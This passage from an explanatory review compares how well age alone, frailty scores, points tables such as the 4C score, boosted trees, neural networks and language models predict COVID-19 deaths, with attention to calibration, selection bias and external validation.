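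The useful diagnoses also varied with age. The most important were diabetes with complications at 45 to 65, past pneumonia and other lung diseases at 65 to 85, and chronic kidney disease over 85. Of the people who died, 81% had high blood pressure, compared with 37% of survivors, an odds ratio of about 7. But high blood pressure dropped out of the final model for all ages, much as it lost its link to mortality after full adjustment in the first OpenSAFELY study.

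### Measurements of the current illness

Measurements taken when a patient arrives tend to add more than old diagnoses do, as in the Canadian study of heart attacks. In COVID-19 the most informative measurement is usually oxygen. Gupta and colleagues found that a single oxygen reading on admission was the strongest predictor of deterioration at a London hospital. The reading's value comes from its timing, since 13 summaries of the veterans' oxygen readings from before infection had a combined AUC of only 0.64.

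Current measurements, such as oxygen level, are more useful among patients admitted to hospital. Doctors admit mainly the sickest young people, so the young patients in a hospital may have oxygen levels as low as those of the old, or lower. If age has an AUC of 0.74, as in the Dutch hospitals, and an oxygen reading has an AUC of 0.70, the two together reach only 0.76 when low oxygen has a correlation of 0.35 with age, as many chronic diseases do. They reach 0.80 when low oxygen is unrelated to age, and 0.82 when it is slightly more common in the young, with a correlation of −0.2.

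Repeating the measurements should help further, since a patient's condition, unlike age, can change during the stay. *COVID-19 ICU mortality prediction* (Lorenzoni, Sella and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 25 intensive care units in the Veneto region of Italy, with a method that combined several machine-learning algorithms. Among 124 patients from the final month of the study, models using only admission data had an AUC of 0.65. Adding data recorded during the stay raised it to 0.81. Age was still the most important predictor in every model.

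However, the added facts were mostly treatments, such as ventilation, drugs to support blood pressure and machines to replace kidney function. Doctors give these because a patient is getting worse, and do not know on the first day which ones the patient will need. The model therefore partly describes how the stay went, and nobody could have reached an AUC of 0.81 at admission.

*Real-time prediction of COVID-19 related mortality using electronic health records* (Schwab, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2021) describes CovEWS (COVID-19 early warning system), the largest attempt at continuous prediction. The study used the records of 66,430 patients from more than 69 healthcare organizations. CovEWS is a Cox model in which a neural network replaces the usual weighted sum. Each new blood test or oxygen reading updates a score from 0 to 100, which gives the patient's risk as a percentile of a reference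 group.

Schwab and colleagues set the CovEWS alarm threshold low enough to catch more than 95% of deaths. In a separate test group of 5,005 patients, specificity at that threshold was 78.8% one hour before death and 69.4% eight days before. About 69 of every 1,000 patients in that group died. Eight days ahead, CovEWS would flag about 66 of them along with 285 survivors, so roughly one in five alarms would be for a patient who died. One hour ahead, it would be one in four.

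CovEWS did better than nearly all the other models and scores in nearly every comparison, but none of them used age alone. Schwab and colleagues compared it with a simpler version of itself, two general hospital scores (SOFA, which measures organ failure, and MEWS, which uses vital signs), and three models designed for COVID-19. The Boston data give a rough idea of how well age would have done. Flagging everyone aged 45 or over would have caught 97.5% of the deaths there, with a specificity of 43%. A slightly higher cutoff that caught 95% would have a specificity of about 50%. Death rates were similar in the Boston and CovEWS patients, so CovEWS probably does improve on age, raising specificity by perhaps 20 percentage points eight days before death and by more in the final hours.

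That gain is uncertain because of when the researchers calculated the score. For patients who died, they calculated it a fixed number of hours before death. For survivors, they used the time of the last entry in the record, when many had presumably recovered. Distinguishing dying patients from recovered ones is easier than predicting which sick patients will die, which is what a doctor on the ward needs to do.

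Many of the inputs were also missing. In the separate test group, 82% of patients had no oxygen reading and 75% had no breathing rate, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Age and diagnoses had no gaps, and they probably accounted for much of the accuracy in that group. The score was too high when read as a probability of death within 24 hours, but its ranking of patients remained largely accurate in June and July 2020, when the death rate in the records had fallen from 5.4% to 0.8%.

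### Frailty

Two 80-year-olds can have very different chances of surviving a serious illness. The Clinical Frailty Scale tries to capture this difference with a single score, which a doctor or nurse assigns based on how well the patient was managing daily life two weeks earlier. Scores of 1 to 4 mean not frail, and 9 means terminally ill. Carter, Keevil and colleagues (2022), in *The Prognostic and Discriminatory Utility of the Clinical Frailty Scale*, tested it on 998 hospital patients aged 65 or over in Britain and Italy, of whom 377 (37.8%) died within 28 days. They also tested the modified frailty index, which hospitals can calculate from records because it counts five items: heart failure, chronic lung disease, diabetes, treatment for high blood pressure, and dependence on others.

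Each model combined one predictor with sex, smoking and a blood marker of inflammation. The AUC was 0.66 with the frailty scale, 0.65 with age and 0.62 with the index. In a second group of 672 patients, from Edinburgh and Cambridge, the AUCs were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers report that the scale's advantage over age was statistically significant in the first group but not in the second. The AUCs are low partly because all the patients were at least 65.

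The frailty scale and age rank patients about equally well but carry different information. Their correlation was only 0.38, and adding the scale to a model that already included age improved its fit considerably. After adjustment for sex, smoking and inflammation, severely frail patients had 2.8 times the odds of death of those who were not frail. Frailty also predicted hospital stays of more than two weeks better than age did (AUC 0.66 against 0.60), which matters for planning hospital beds.

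Frailty also adds information to detailed measures of acute illness. *Impact of frailty on clinical outcomes in patients with and without COVID-19* covers 3,006 intensive care patients with COVID-19 in Australia and New Zealand. Each extra point on the frailty scale multiplied the odds of death by 1.29 after adjustment for sex and a standard intensive care estimate of the risk of death. The figure was 1.24 among patients without COVID-19, so most of the effect is not specific to the virus. Frailty may matter most after the infection has passed. *Clinical frailty, and not features of acute infection, is associated with late mortality* examines deaths within and after the first 28 days separately and links frailty to the later ones.

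### Selection by admission

Most of these studies include only hospitalised patients, which changes how strongly any risk factor appears to predict death. Suppose that 10,000 people aged 40 and 10,000 aged 80 catch the virus. Severe pneumonia develops in 2% of the younger group and 20% of the older group, and hospitals admit only those people. Of the patients admitted, 4% of the younger and 40% of the older die, and nobody else does. That makes 8 deaths among the 40-year-olds and 800 among the 80-year-olds, so an infected 80-year-old is 100 times as likely to die as an infected 40-year-old. Among hospital patients, the older group's risk is only 10 times as high, because that comparison leaves out its tenfold higher risk of being admitted.

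Comorbidities can lose even more of their predictive value in hospital data. If diabetes doubled the chance of severe pneumonia but had no effect afterwards, infected people with diabetes would die at twice the usual rate, but those in hospital would die at the same rate as other patients. A researcher with only hospital data would conclude that diabetes doesn't help predict death. Chatterjee and colleagues say the most important shortcoming of their data is that they cover only admitted patients, and accept that comorbidities might predict better in the general population. Their result is therefore weakest for its intended use, advising people who are not yet infected. This problem affects the Boston data less because only a quarter of those patients were admitted, and medical history still added only about 0.03 to age in that dataset.

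Hospital data also leave out some deaths. In Boston, 23% of the people who died had not been in hospital. Among the 14,215 patients in the main test group for CovEWS, about a third of the deaths were in people with no recorded admission, though some may have gone to a hospital outside the network. If the missing deaths are mostly of very old people who stayed at home or in a care home, this is another reason hospital data understate the effect of age.

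Admission policies also differ between places, which may be why age predicted death so much better in Liège than in the Netherlands. A hospital that admits milder cases has more young, low-risk patients, whom an age-only model ranks correctly. The Belgian patients had a median age of 58 and 8.6% of them died, compared with 68 and 24.3% for the Dutch patients. Chatterjee and colleagues think age explains most of the difference in death rates, but they could not compare the hospitals' admission rules because the Dutch group had no strict ones.

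### Decisions to limit treatment

Selection by admission mostly makes age look less important, but decisions about treatment can make it look more important. Doctors are less likely to put very old patients on a ventilator, and some patients refuse one. If some of those patients would have survived with full treatment, their deaths are counted as an effect of age even though the treatment decision was partly responsible. In a hypothetical hospital where 15% of 60-year-olds and 40% of 80-year-olds die, the odds ratio is 3.8. If full treatment would have prevented a quarter of the deaths among the 80-year-olds, it would lower their death rate to 30% and the odds ratio to 2.4.

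Schwab and colleagues raise the same problem with CovEWS. Many patients who die in hospital do so after doctors stop treatment, so a model trained on deaths may partly predict when doctors will stop. Such a model is accurate only where doctors and patients make these decisions in similar ways. It can also reinforce those decisions, because a high predicted risk gives doctors a reason to stop treatment, and the death then appears to confirm the prediction. The CovEWS data did not include do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to try to restart a patient's heart. Including them might have made the model more accurate, but partly by giving it the doctors' own forecasts.

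Replacing age with frailty does not avoid the problem. Early in the pandemic, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised hospitals to score patients aged 65 and over on the Clinical Frailty Scale, according to *Frailty Pathogenesis, Assessment, and Management in Older Adults With COVID-19*. Carter and colleagues say the purpose was to guide clinical decisions. Doctors therefore probably treated some of the British patients in their study less intensively because of the same score whose accuracy the study measured.

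None of these studies measures how many deaths followed from limits on treatment, but such limits cannot explain most of the age gradient. Levin and colleagues' IFR curve was about as steep below 60 as above it, and doctors rarely withhold intensive care from a 45-year-old because of age. In the Veneto units, 85% of the patients used to build the main model received invasive ventilation, and age was still the leading predictor. Treatment limits probably distort results most in studies of patients over 65 on ordinary wards, where age and frailty each rank patients by risk only modestly better than chance and where doctors most often have to decide how far to treat.

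## Simple equations and machine learning on the same patients

To measure what a more flexible algorithm adds, Knight and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same hospital patients they used to develop their simple 4C Mortality Score.

### How the 4C score works

The researchers began with 41 possible predictors, all measured at admission. They merged the separate comorbidities into one count and dropped 13 predictors that were missing from too many records, which left 21.

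The researchers used generalized additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each measurement instead of a straight line, to choose among the 21 predictors. Eight stood out, and they used the curves to set the cutoffs between bands. All eight remained in the lasso regression that they used to assign points. The researchers had decided on bands in advance because they wanted a score that a doctor could add up at the bedside without an app or a website.

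The table shows the full score, with a worked example for a 74-year-old man with diabetes. Urea builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, C-reactive protein rises with inflammation, and a Glasgow coma scale score of 15 means the patient is fully alert.

| Input | Points | Example patient | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 50: 0; 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 | 74 | 6 |
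| Sex | Female: 0; male: 1 | Male | 1 |
| Number of comorbidities | None: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 | One | 1 |
| Breaths per minute | Under 20: 0; 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing room air | 92% or more: 0; under 92%: 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Glasgow coma scale | 15: 0; under 15: 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Urea (mmol/L) | Under 7: 0; 7–14: 1; over 14: 3 | 8 | 1 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | Under 50: 0; 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 | 120 | 2 |
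| Total | 0 to 21 | | 14 |

The researchers tested the score on 22,361 later patients, and 42% of those with 13 or 14 points died. A 45-year-old man with the same readings would score 8, and 13% of patients with 7 or 8 points died. An 82-year-old woman with one comorbidity and normal readings would also score 8, so the score gives her the same risk as the much sicker 45-year-old.

Age can contribute 7 of the 21 points, more than twice as many as any other input. Through most of the score's range, each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.3. A decade of age adds two points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7, so they double roughly every 12 years. In the Dutch hospital data they doubled every nine years. The odds rise more slowly with age here, probably because the score also counts comorbidities and kidney function, which worsen with age and account for part of its effect.

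Grouping ages into bands loses some information. A man gains two points for age on his 70th birthday and none for the next ten years. The score gives an 81-year-old and a 95-year-old the same seven points for age, and about 40% of the later patients were 80 or over.

### The points table against boosted trees

For the comparison, Knight and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. They trained it on a random 80% of the original patients and adjusted its settings on the other 20%. These are the results on the later patients, whom neither model had seen:

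| Model | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4C score, eight inputs | 0.767 (0.760 to 0.773) | 0.171 |
| XGBoost, more than 20 inputs | 0.779 (0.772 to 0.785) | 0.197 |

XGBoost ranked 12 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 than the simple score did. That small gain overstates the algorithm's contribution, because XGBoost also had more inputs and used exact measurements instead of bands. Knight and colleagues report that including the individual comorbidities made little difference, but in the English population data, knowing which diseases a person had did help after age 70. In a hospital, the oxygen and kidney readings may already reflect most of what a diagnosis would add.

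The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted risk, so lower is better. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk, the squared error is 0.36 (0.6²) if the patient dies and 0.16 (0.4²) if the patient survives. Predicting the average death rate of 30.1% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.301 × 0.699, or 0.210. The 4C score improved on that by 19%, but XGBoost by only 6%.

XGBoost was slightly better at ranking patients and clearly worse at estimating their risk. The training method may explain the worse estimates. The researchers trained XGBoost to minimize classification errors, meaning the number of patients it put on the wrong side of a cutoff (normally 50%). Predictions of 5% and 45% are then equally good for a patient who survives, so this training does little to make the probabilities accurate. The researchers then chose the model's settings by AUC, which doesn't measure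 that accuracy either.

If the researchers had trained the trees to predict probabilities, or recalibrated the output, XGBoost might have matched or slightly beaten the 4C score's Brier score. The gap of 0.026 is therefore weak evidence against boosted trees in general.

### The same two methods with age as the only input

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of COVID-19 Mortality With Limited Attributes* (Doyle, 2021) compared logistic regression with a random forest using 25 inputs, then 7, then 1. The 25 inputs covered age, sex, symptoms and existing diseases. The data came from a public dataset of 2.7 million people in 146 countries, but only 212 of them had an entry for all 25 inputs.

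An earlier draft of the study also reported results using age alone in a larger group of 5,121 patients. The two methods performed almost identically, as expected in theory for a single input. Both predicted 77% to 79% of the deaths and classified 71% to 73% of all patients correctly.

In the published paper, a random forest with seven inputs reached 92.5% accuracy in the 212 patients. That is about 20 percentage points higher than age alone, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from very different patients. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, depends heavily on how many of them die. Of the 212 patients, 137 died, so predicting death for everyone would be right 65% of the time. Of the 5,121, 18.9% died, so predicting survival for everyone would be right 81% of the time, which is more accurate than either age-only model even though it identifies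 none of the deaths.

The 212 patients were also an unusual group, about one in 12,600 of the full collection, selected because every field in their records was filled in. The inputs included pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Both are stages of the fatal illness itself, and a doctor may not see them until late. A single input, which was age in all but a few runs, reached 81.6% accuracy in the 212 patients, about 10 percentage points higher than age alone in the larger group. So around half of the apparent gain came from using different patients.

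Among the 212 patients, the forest outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.963 against 0.886 on all 25 inputs. The paper gives each figure a margin of error of about one percentage point or less, which seems to reflect only repeated reshuffling of the same 212 people. With 75 survivors, the margin for new patients would be nearer four points for the regression. The forest's lead may be real in this group, but it can't be relied on to hold in others.

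### Studies that favor flexible models

Other researchers have reported strong results for machine learning with far more patients. *At-Admission Prediction of Mortality and Pulmonary Embolism in COVID-19 Patients* (Mesinovic, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used hospital records of more than 800,000 people in 53 countries. Two studies used the UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. *Machine learning approach to dynamic risk modeling of mortality in COVID-19* (Dabbah, Reed and colleagues, 2021) covered 11,245 volunteers who tested positive, and *Identifying Predictors of COVID-19 Mortality Using Machine Learning* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covered 14,877. *Developing and validating multi-modal models for mortality prediction in COVID-19 patients* (Wu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2021) combined the records and chest X-rays of 1,628 hospital patients in Madrid.

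None of the four reports the AUC of an age-only model. However, three of them give the average age and standard deviation of the people who died and of the survivors, so the bell-curve formula can estimate it. For the international data it gives

AUC = Φ((67.5 − 53.2)/√(16.1² + 21.0²)) = Φ(0.54) = 0.71

Wan and colleagues' patients had nearly the same ages as the other Biobank group, so the same estimate serves for both.

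| Study | Deaths in the test data | Age alone, estimated AUC | Linear method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesinovic and colleagues | About 33,000 | 0.71 | 0.729 | 0.742 |
| Dabbah and colleagues | 640 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Wan and colleagues | 157 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Wu and colleagues, records only | 189 | 0.77 | – | 0.82 |
| Wu and colleagues, records and X-ray | 189 | 0.77 | – | 0.85 |

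The international study gives the most reliable comparison of algorithms because its test data include tens of thousands of deaths. The researchers held back a random fifth of the patients for testing. XGBoost's AUC was 0.013 higher than logistic regression's, almost the same as its lead over the 4C score. Within age bands the lead was slightly larger, about 0.02, but neither method ranked patients well. Among patients aged 60 to 80, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.636 and logistic regression 0.617.

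The dozens of inputs besides age added only about 0.03 to the AUC in this study, partly because the data were limited. The researchers left out laboratory results, and nearly 70% of the records lacked information on common symptoms such as fever and cough. They also grouped ages into 20-year bands, so the models treated patients aged 61 and 79 as the same age. The 4C score had a higher AUC with eight inputs, including oxygen saturation, urea and C-reactive protein, though in different patients.

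Mesinovic and colleagues also show that accuracy can be misleading. Linear discriminant analysis had the highest accuracy of all their methods, 78%, because it predicted that nearly everyone would survive, but it identified only 8% of the deaths.

The Biobank study by Dabbah and colleagues is presented as machine learning, but a Cox regression with the same 64 inputs did slightly better than the random forest (AUC 0.91 against 0.90). Both beat QCOVID, which had an AUC of 0.84 in these patients, about the same as the estimate for age alone. The comparison is unfair to QCOVID, which also has to account for the chance of infection and does not include recent symptoms.

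Some of the inputs that gave the Biobank models their lead are also suspicious. One was a diagnosis of non-bacterial pneumonia in the month before the positive test, excluding the last week. Of the people who died, 42% had this diagnosis, compared with 5% of survivors. Tests were often hard to get at the time, so some of these cases were probably unconfirmed COVID-19. A model that includes them partly detects severe COVID-19 instead of predicting it from earlier health.

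Dabbah and colleagues used leave-one-out validation, training the model on everyone but one person, predicting that person's outcome, and repeating this for each person. But they seem to have used the same patients to cut about 12,000 possible inputs to 64, so the test data would not be fully separate and the AUC would be too high. When they retrained the Cox model without age, its AUC fell only to 0.90. Like the study of veterans' laboratory histories, this result shows that other facts can stand in for age, but it doesn't show how much they add to it.

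Wan and colleagues tested four methods on a random fifth of their patients. The random forest had an AUC of 0.86, a neural network 0.84, boosted trees 0.83, and a linear support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a weighted sum, 0.81. If age alone reaches 0.83, then using 71 inputs gave three of the four methods little or no advantage over age. The linear method would then have done worse than age alone, which suggests a problem with how it was set up, since a weighted sum can give every input except age a weight of zero. The researchers also compared their forest with published AUCs of other scores, including 0.79 for the 4C score, but those came from other patients.

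Their predicted risks were also far too high. The forest gave 190 people a risk of 40% to 50%, and 22% of them died. Counting each patient at the midpoint of their risk band gives about 490 predicted deaths in the test data, but only 157 occurred. This is probably because the researchers added artificial deaths to the training data, a common technique that helps an algorithm learn from a rare outcome but also makes it overestimate how common that outcome is. Recalibration could correct this.

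### Chest X-rays

Flexible algorithms should be most useful with images. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death within 30 days from each Madrid patient's first chest X-ray. They then gave its output to a second model, along with age, sex, 12 comorbidities and 23 laboratory measurements. The AUC was 0.81 with the X-ray alone, 0.82 with the patient records alone and 0.85 with both. Age and the X-ray prediction carried the most weight in the combined model.

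The combined model was also the best of the three in two hospitals abroad:

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | Records only | X-ray only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 1,628 | 189 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hoboken, New Jersey | 201 | 87 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Seoul | 315 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A gain of 0.02 or 0.03 in all three places suggests that an X-ray adds something. Each gain is within the margin of error, though, and the Seoul figures are based on five deaths, all men. The X-ray's 0.81 may also partly reflect age, since old lungs and bones look different from young ones. Wu and colleagues cite other research in which networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied on text markers on the film instead of the lungs. To guard against this, they trained their network to focus on the lungs and the center of the chest, and maps of its attention suggest that it mostly did.

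The gain has to justify taking and processing an X-ray for each patient. About a third of the Madrid patients had no X-ray from admission, and the researchers had to leave them out.

More recent studies of records alone have not established that flexible methods predict deaths better. *Machine Learning-Based Identification of Risk Factors for ICU Mortality*, which covers 8,902 intensive care patients, reports that a linear model predicted COVID-19 deaths about as well as non-linear ones. *Development of a machine learning-based mortality prediction model*, a study of patients with mental disorders at ten Chinese hospitals, favors a neural network with an AUC of 0.911, but the test group was only 131 people and the confidence interval runs from 0.832 to 0.990. The researchers also chose the network as the best of several models on those same 131 people, which tends to overstate the chosen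 model's performance. The network's leading predictor was hormone therapy given alongside other care, which may indicate that doctors already considered the patient very ill.

### Language models

In zero-shot prediction, a language model makes a prediction from a table without any training on patient data. The researcher writes a patient's row as text, such as "age 71, oxygen 89%", and asks for the probability of death. Researchers can also train the model further on real outcomes.

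Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues tested how well language models predict COVID-19 mortality in *Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction*. According to *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), they concluded that classical machine learning did better on structured data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report the opposite for their own language model, which they say outperformed boosted trees and random forests on COVID-19 outcomes.

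In a much broader test, *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with 11 conventional methods and 5 older BERT-type language models. One of its data sets covers 485 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China, with their age, sex, and 73 laboratory tests and vital signs. On this data set, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.994 after training on just ten examples.

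Ten examples are too few to forecast death that accurately. The models could score so well because they used data from the whole hospital stay and made their predictions at discharge, when the last blood tests show whether the patient is recovering or dying. Near-perfect results on this table therefore don't show how well any model would predict death on the day of admission, as the 4C score does.

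The researchers' other data came from general hospital patients in Boston. On records in table form, a neural network designed for health records had an AUC of 0.943 after full training. GPT-4o, with no training but a carefully written prompt that included examples, reached 0.860, ahead of the same network trained on ten examples (0.800). This suggests that language models could be useful early in a new epidemic, when there are few outcomes to learn from. However, the test group of 200 patients included only 17 deaths, so the models could easily rank differently in another sample.

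The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of algorithm did in the large COVID-19 studies. GPT-4o's AUC on the same patients was 0.762 when only the examples were removed from the prompt. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* describes similar instability in predicting deaths from brain hemorrhage and advises caution in treating a language model's number as a patient's risk.

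Language models did best on free text. From the notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death with an AUC of 0.908 without training for this task. GatorTron, the best of the older models, reached 0.880 after training on clinical notes and further fine-tuning. Notes contain judgments that are missing from tables of patient data, such as a nurse's remark that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. But the test group included only 20 deaths, too few to show that the difference of 0.028 is real.

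Zhu, Gao and colleagues did not include an age-and-sex model among their baselines. Their results therefore rank elaborate models against each other without showing how much any of them improves on predictions from age and sex, which every hospital knows. This includes the study's transformers, the type of neural network behind GatorTron and the large language models.

Doctors also reviewed the language models' explanations. In 28% of 60 false alarms, at least one reviewer found a factual error, such as a disease the patient did not have. A points table uses only the comorbidities entered into it, though the person filling it in can make a mistake.

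Other comparisons outside COVID-19 have had mixed results. Brown, Yan and colleagues found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that models trained on a hospital's own data did better than large language models. *DeVisE* (2025) reports that language models, logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost predicted hospital deaths about equally well. The best models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, particularly with clinical notes.

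### Whether COVID-19 is typical

The small gain from flexible algorithms is consistent with earlier research. In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues published a systematic review of clinical prediction studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression. According to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, the review found no difference in accuracy among studies at low risk of bias, but machine learning tended to be more accurate in studies at high risk of bias.

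The later review that cites them covers patients who had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. It found that machine learning was marginally better at predicting major bleeding and a combined measure of heart complications, but all the studies were at high risk of bias and only one algorithm had undergone external validation. A review of stroke models, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, reports an average AUC of 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). The reviewers suspect that small samples and overfitting explain the wider spread for machine learning.

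The COVID-19 studies follow the same pattern. With thousands of deaths in the test data, boosted trees led by 0.012 in Britain and 0.013 internationally. The large leads come from small groups, such as Doyle's 212 patients, or from comparisons with scores that used different inputs. COVID-19 is unusual in how much of the accuracy comes from a single input. In the international data, age alone would account for about 0.21 of the 0.24 by which XGBoost beat random guessing.

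*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that no method is best everywhere and that better data would improve predictions more than more complex models. It accepts that machine learning is clearly superior for images and text, but describes its gains on tabular clinical data as inconsistent. The international COVID-19 data support this argument. Recording an exact age and an oxygen reading for every patient would probably have improved the predictions by more than the 0.013 that XGBoost gained over logistic regression, because no algorithm can recover missing measurements.

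## Published models tested in new hospitals

The tests of the 4C score and most machine-learning models used patients from the same hospitals or datasets as the development data. A hospital considering a published model needs to know whether it ranks patients accurately by risk of death in hospitals that were not part of its development, and whether it does so better than age alone.

Laure Wynants and colleagues have tracked COVID-19 models in a living review, first published in the *BMJ* in 2020 and updated as new studies appeared. According to its website, COVID-PRECISE, the reviewers screened more than 126,000 studies and checked each model's data, predictors, outcomes and statistical analysis. Most developers reported moderate to excellent accuracy, but the reviewers judged most of the studies, including those that used advanced artificial intelligence, to be biased and probably too optimistic.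 *Seek COVER* (Williams, Markus and colleagues, 2022) lists the main criticisms of the early models as small samples, poor reporting and a lack of external validation. Wynants and colleagues rated QCOVID at low risk of bias and the 4C score at unclear risk.

### Twenty-two models in a London hospital

Gupta and colleagues took the review's list of models as of 5 May 2020 and added a few scores that hospitals already used. They found 37 studies and could rebuild 22 models from 19 of them. They excluded models with unpublished equations and those that needed a CT scan or an arterial blood sample, which the hospital did not take routinely. Seventeen of the 22 models were made for COVID-19, ten of them from Chinese data. The other five were older scores for emergency patients, hospital inpatients or people with infections.

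The test patients were 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital between February and April 2020, with a median age of 66. The researchers used each patient's first measurements, taken within 24 hours of arrival, and followed everyone for more than 30 days. During the study, 115 patients (28%) died and 180 (44%) deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more help with breathing than ordinary oxygen.

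Gupta and colleagues also chose five single measurements in advance as benchmarks: age, the Clinical Frailty Scale, oxygen saturation on room air, C-reactive protein and the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Of these, age predicted death best. The table compares age with the ten models that predict death. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that damaged cells release, and D-dimer is a fragment of dissolving blood clots.

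| Model | Inputs | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | Age | 0.76 |
| REMS (emergency patients) | Age, oxygen, breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, alertness | 0.76 |
| Xie | Age, oxygen, LDH, lymphocytes | 0.76 |
| CURB-65 (pneumonia) | Age over 65, confusion, urea, breathing rate, blood pressure | 0.75 |
| Hu | Age, C-reactive protein, D-dimer, lymphocytes | 0.74 |
| Lu | Age 60 or over, C-reactive protein | 0.72 |
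| Caramelo | Age and five comorbidities | 0.71 |
| Zhang | Age, sex and five blood tests | 0.70 |
| Bello-Chavolla | Age bands, diabetes, obesity and other conditions | 0.66 |
| qSOFA (infection) | Blood pressure, breathing rate, alertness | 0.60 |
| Yan | LDH, C-reactive protein, lymphocytes | 0.58 |

The two models without age performed worst. Even the Caramelo model, which was fitted to simulated patients, did much better than either. None of the eight models that include age beat age alone. Several of them lose information by grouping age into two or three bands.

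Oxygen saturation was the best single measurement for predicting deterioration, with an AUC of 0.76. The twelve models that predict deterioration had AUCs from 0.56 to 0.78. NEWS2, a score that British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, was one of the two at 0.78. But its AUC is for the first 24 hours, while the one for oxygen saturation covers the whole hospital stay. Predictions over short periods were generally more accurate, so the difference of 0.02 overstates NEWS2's advantage.

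Most of the models that give probabilities gave inaccurate ones. The Huang model, which predicts severe disease, overestimated the odds of deterioration about 70-fold. Others exaggerated the differences between patients. The calibration slope measures this, with 1 being ideal and lower values meaning more exaggeration. The Zhang model for death had a slope of 0.29, so where it estimated a tenfold difference in odds between two patients, the real difference was about twofold.

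### How the decision curves were drawn

Gupta and colleagues then compared the models by net benefit at every treatment threshold from 0 to 50%. They first recalibrated each model to the London patients by fitting a logistic regression with the model's output as its only input. They did the same for age and oxygen saturation, so that every predictor produced realistic probabilities. At each threshold, they subtracted the net benefit of treating everyone, or of using the best single measurement, from the model's net benefit. They plotted this difference against the threshold, and the curve is above zero wherever the model is the better choice.

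At higher treatment thresholds, all the models had a higher net benefit than treating everyone. None had a consistently higher net benefit than age alone for predicting death, or than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration.

A rough calculation indicates how small the differences are likely to be. At a threshold of 20%, each needless treatment counts a quarter as much as a death correctly predicted. Treating everyone then scores 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.10. By the bell-curve formula, an age-only model with an AUC of 0.76 would flag about 83% of the patients who die and 48% of the survivors:

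0.28 × 0.83 − 0.72 × 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.146

A model with an AUC of 0.78 would score about 0.152. Its gain over age is equivalent to finding less than one extra death per 100 patients, which a study with 115 deaths cannot reliably detect. The London results therefore rule out a large advantage for these models over age, but not a small one.

Recalibrating first also helped the published models by removing their errors in absolute risk. A doctor using the original equations would have made worse decisions than the curves suggest.

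The study also covers only one hospital in the first wave, and its search ended before the 4C score and QCOVID appeared. Doctors had measured LDH in only 183 of the 411 patients and D-dimer in 153. The researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data and combines the results. They got similar results using only patients with complete data, but the AUCs of models that need these tests are less certain than the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the Yan model's AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.67.

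### A decision tree from Wuhan

The Yan model had looked nearly perfect where it was made. Yan and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, using 375 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, of whom 174 died. They used boosted trees to pick out the three most informative blood tests and then fitted a single decision tree that a doctor could follow by hand:

1. If LDH is above 365 units per liter, predict death.
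2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein is below 41.2 mg per liter, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they do not.

The researchers tested the tree on 110 later patients from the same hospital, of whom 13 died, and reported that it predicted outcomes about ten days ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, give its scores as 100% for predicting survival and 81% for predicting death. Those figures fit a tree that predicted 16 deaths, including all 13 that occurred. Thirteen deaths are too few to establish much, since a tree that correctly predicted only 80% of deaths on average would still predict all 13 about one time in 18.

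It was also unusually easy to distinguish the Wuhan patients who died from those who survived. Zhou, Chen and Lei (2020), in *Do not forget interaction*, fitted logistic regressions to the same data. LDH alone had a cross-validated AUC of 0.957, and adding the other two tests and two interactions raised it only to 0.972. Boosted trees could predict the outcomes of these 485 patients almost perfectly after training on ten examples. One reason is that Yan and colleagues scored the tree on each patient's latest complete blood sample, when many patients were already clearly recovering or dying. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' regression was also right for 94% of all 909 samples from different days of the stay, although most of those samples came from patients used to build it.

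The tree's first test predicts death when LDH is above 365. In London, the median among patients with an LDH result was 395, so the tree predicted death for more than half of them on that test alone, but only 28% of all the patients died.

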